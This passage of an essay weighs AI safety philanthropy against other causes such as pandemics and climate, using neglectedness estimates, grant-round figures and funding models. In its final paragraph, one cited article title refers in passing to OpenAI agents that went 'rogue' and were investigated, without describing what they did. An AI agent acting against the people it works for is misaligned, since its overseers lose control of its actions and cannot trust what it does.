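Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace AI safety's rise from a niche to a mainstream movement in the 2020s. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe pro-safety political committees as a major funding force before that year's US elections. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that AI safety is no longer a fringe concern and increasingly resembles climate change. That is a fair description of its public profile, but climate finance, at about $1.6 trillion a year, is still more than 800 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety.

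*The Soul of EA* debate is about whether effective altruists still compare causes at all. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that many prominent people and organisations in the movement now act as though making advanced AI go well were all that mattered. This attitude implies that effective altruism has already identified the right problem and has no further use. Anyone who accepts the ITN framework would be mistaken to think so, because a ranking of causes becomes out of date as people act on it.

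Engineered pandemics are a strong candidate for additional funding. 80,000 Hours ranks them nearly level with its two main AI problems and considers them unusually solvable. For example, regular sequencing of waste water could reveal a new virus early, and governments could stockpile better protective equipment. 80,000 Hours estimates that less than $100 million a year goes to the most effective work against worst-case pandemics. That may be too low, since Coefficient Giving alone had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity in 2026 by September. But even $200 million a year would give a neglectedness score of 5.4, about two points higher than AI risk's. In 2017, AI risk scored four points higher than pandemics. Both comparisons depend on how narrowly people define the work, but a donor can no longer assume that AI risk is more neglected.

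AI safety still has funding gaps, especially for small projects. Manifund reports that a $1 million funding round in 2026 received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding all 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. A small donor could help fill gaps like this, but they are too small to absorb much of the money that may be coming.

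Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of the money, and the philosopher Peter Singer sees a rare opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. If donors divide the money widely, other causes will become less neglected too.

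In the main scenario modeled in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. Spending the full $6.84 billion would lower AI risk's total on the old rubric to about 21.3. The model is very uncertain, and Manifund's funders already expect to commit twice the $0.92 billion limit in 2026. Either the field can grow faster than Chuzeville assumes, or donors are already paying for work that will achieve much less per dollar.

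The money could also disappear. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that much of the expected funding depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several existing donors are also heavily exposed. A crash could make AI safety neglected again. But one of the people Chen consulted suggests that funding might also be worth less after a crash, and Chen thinks a crash would probably mean that AI was improving more slowly.
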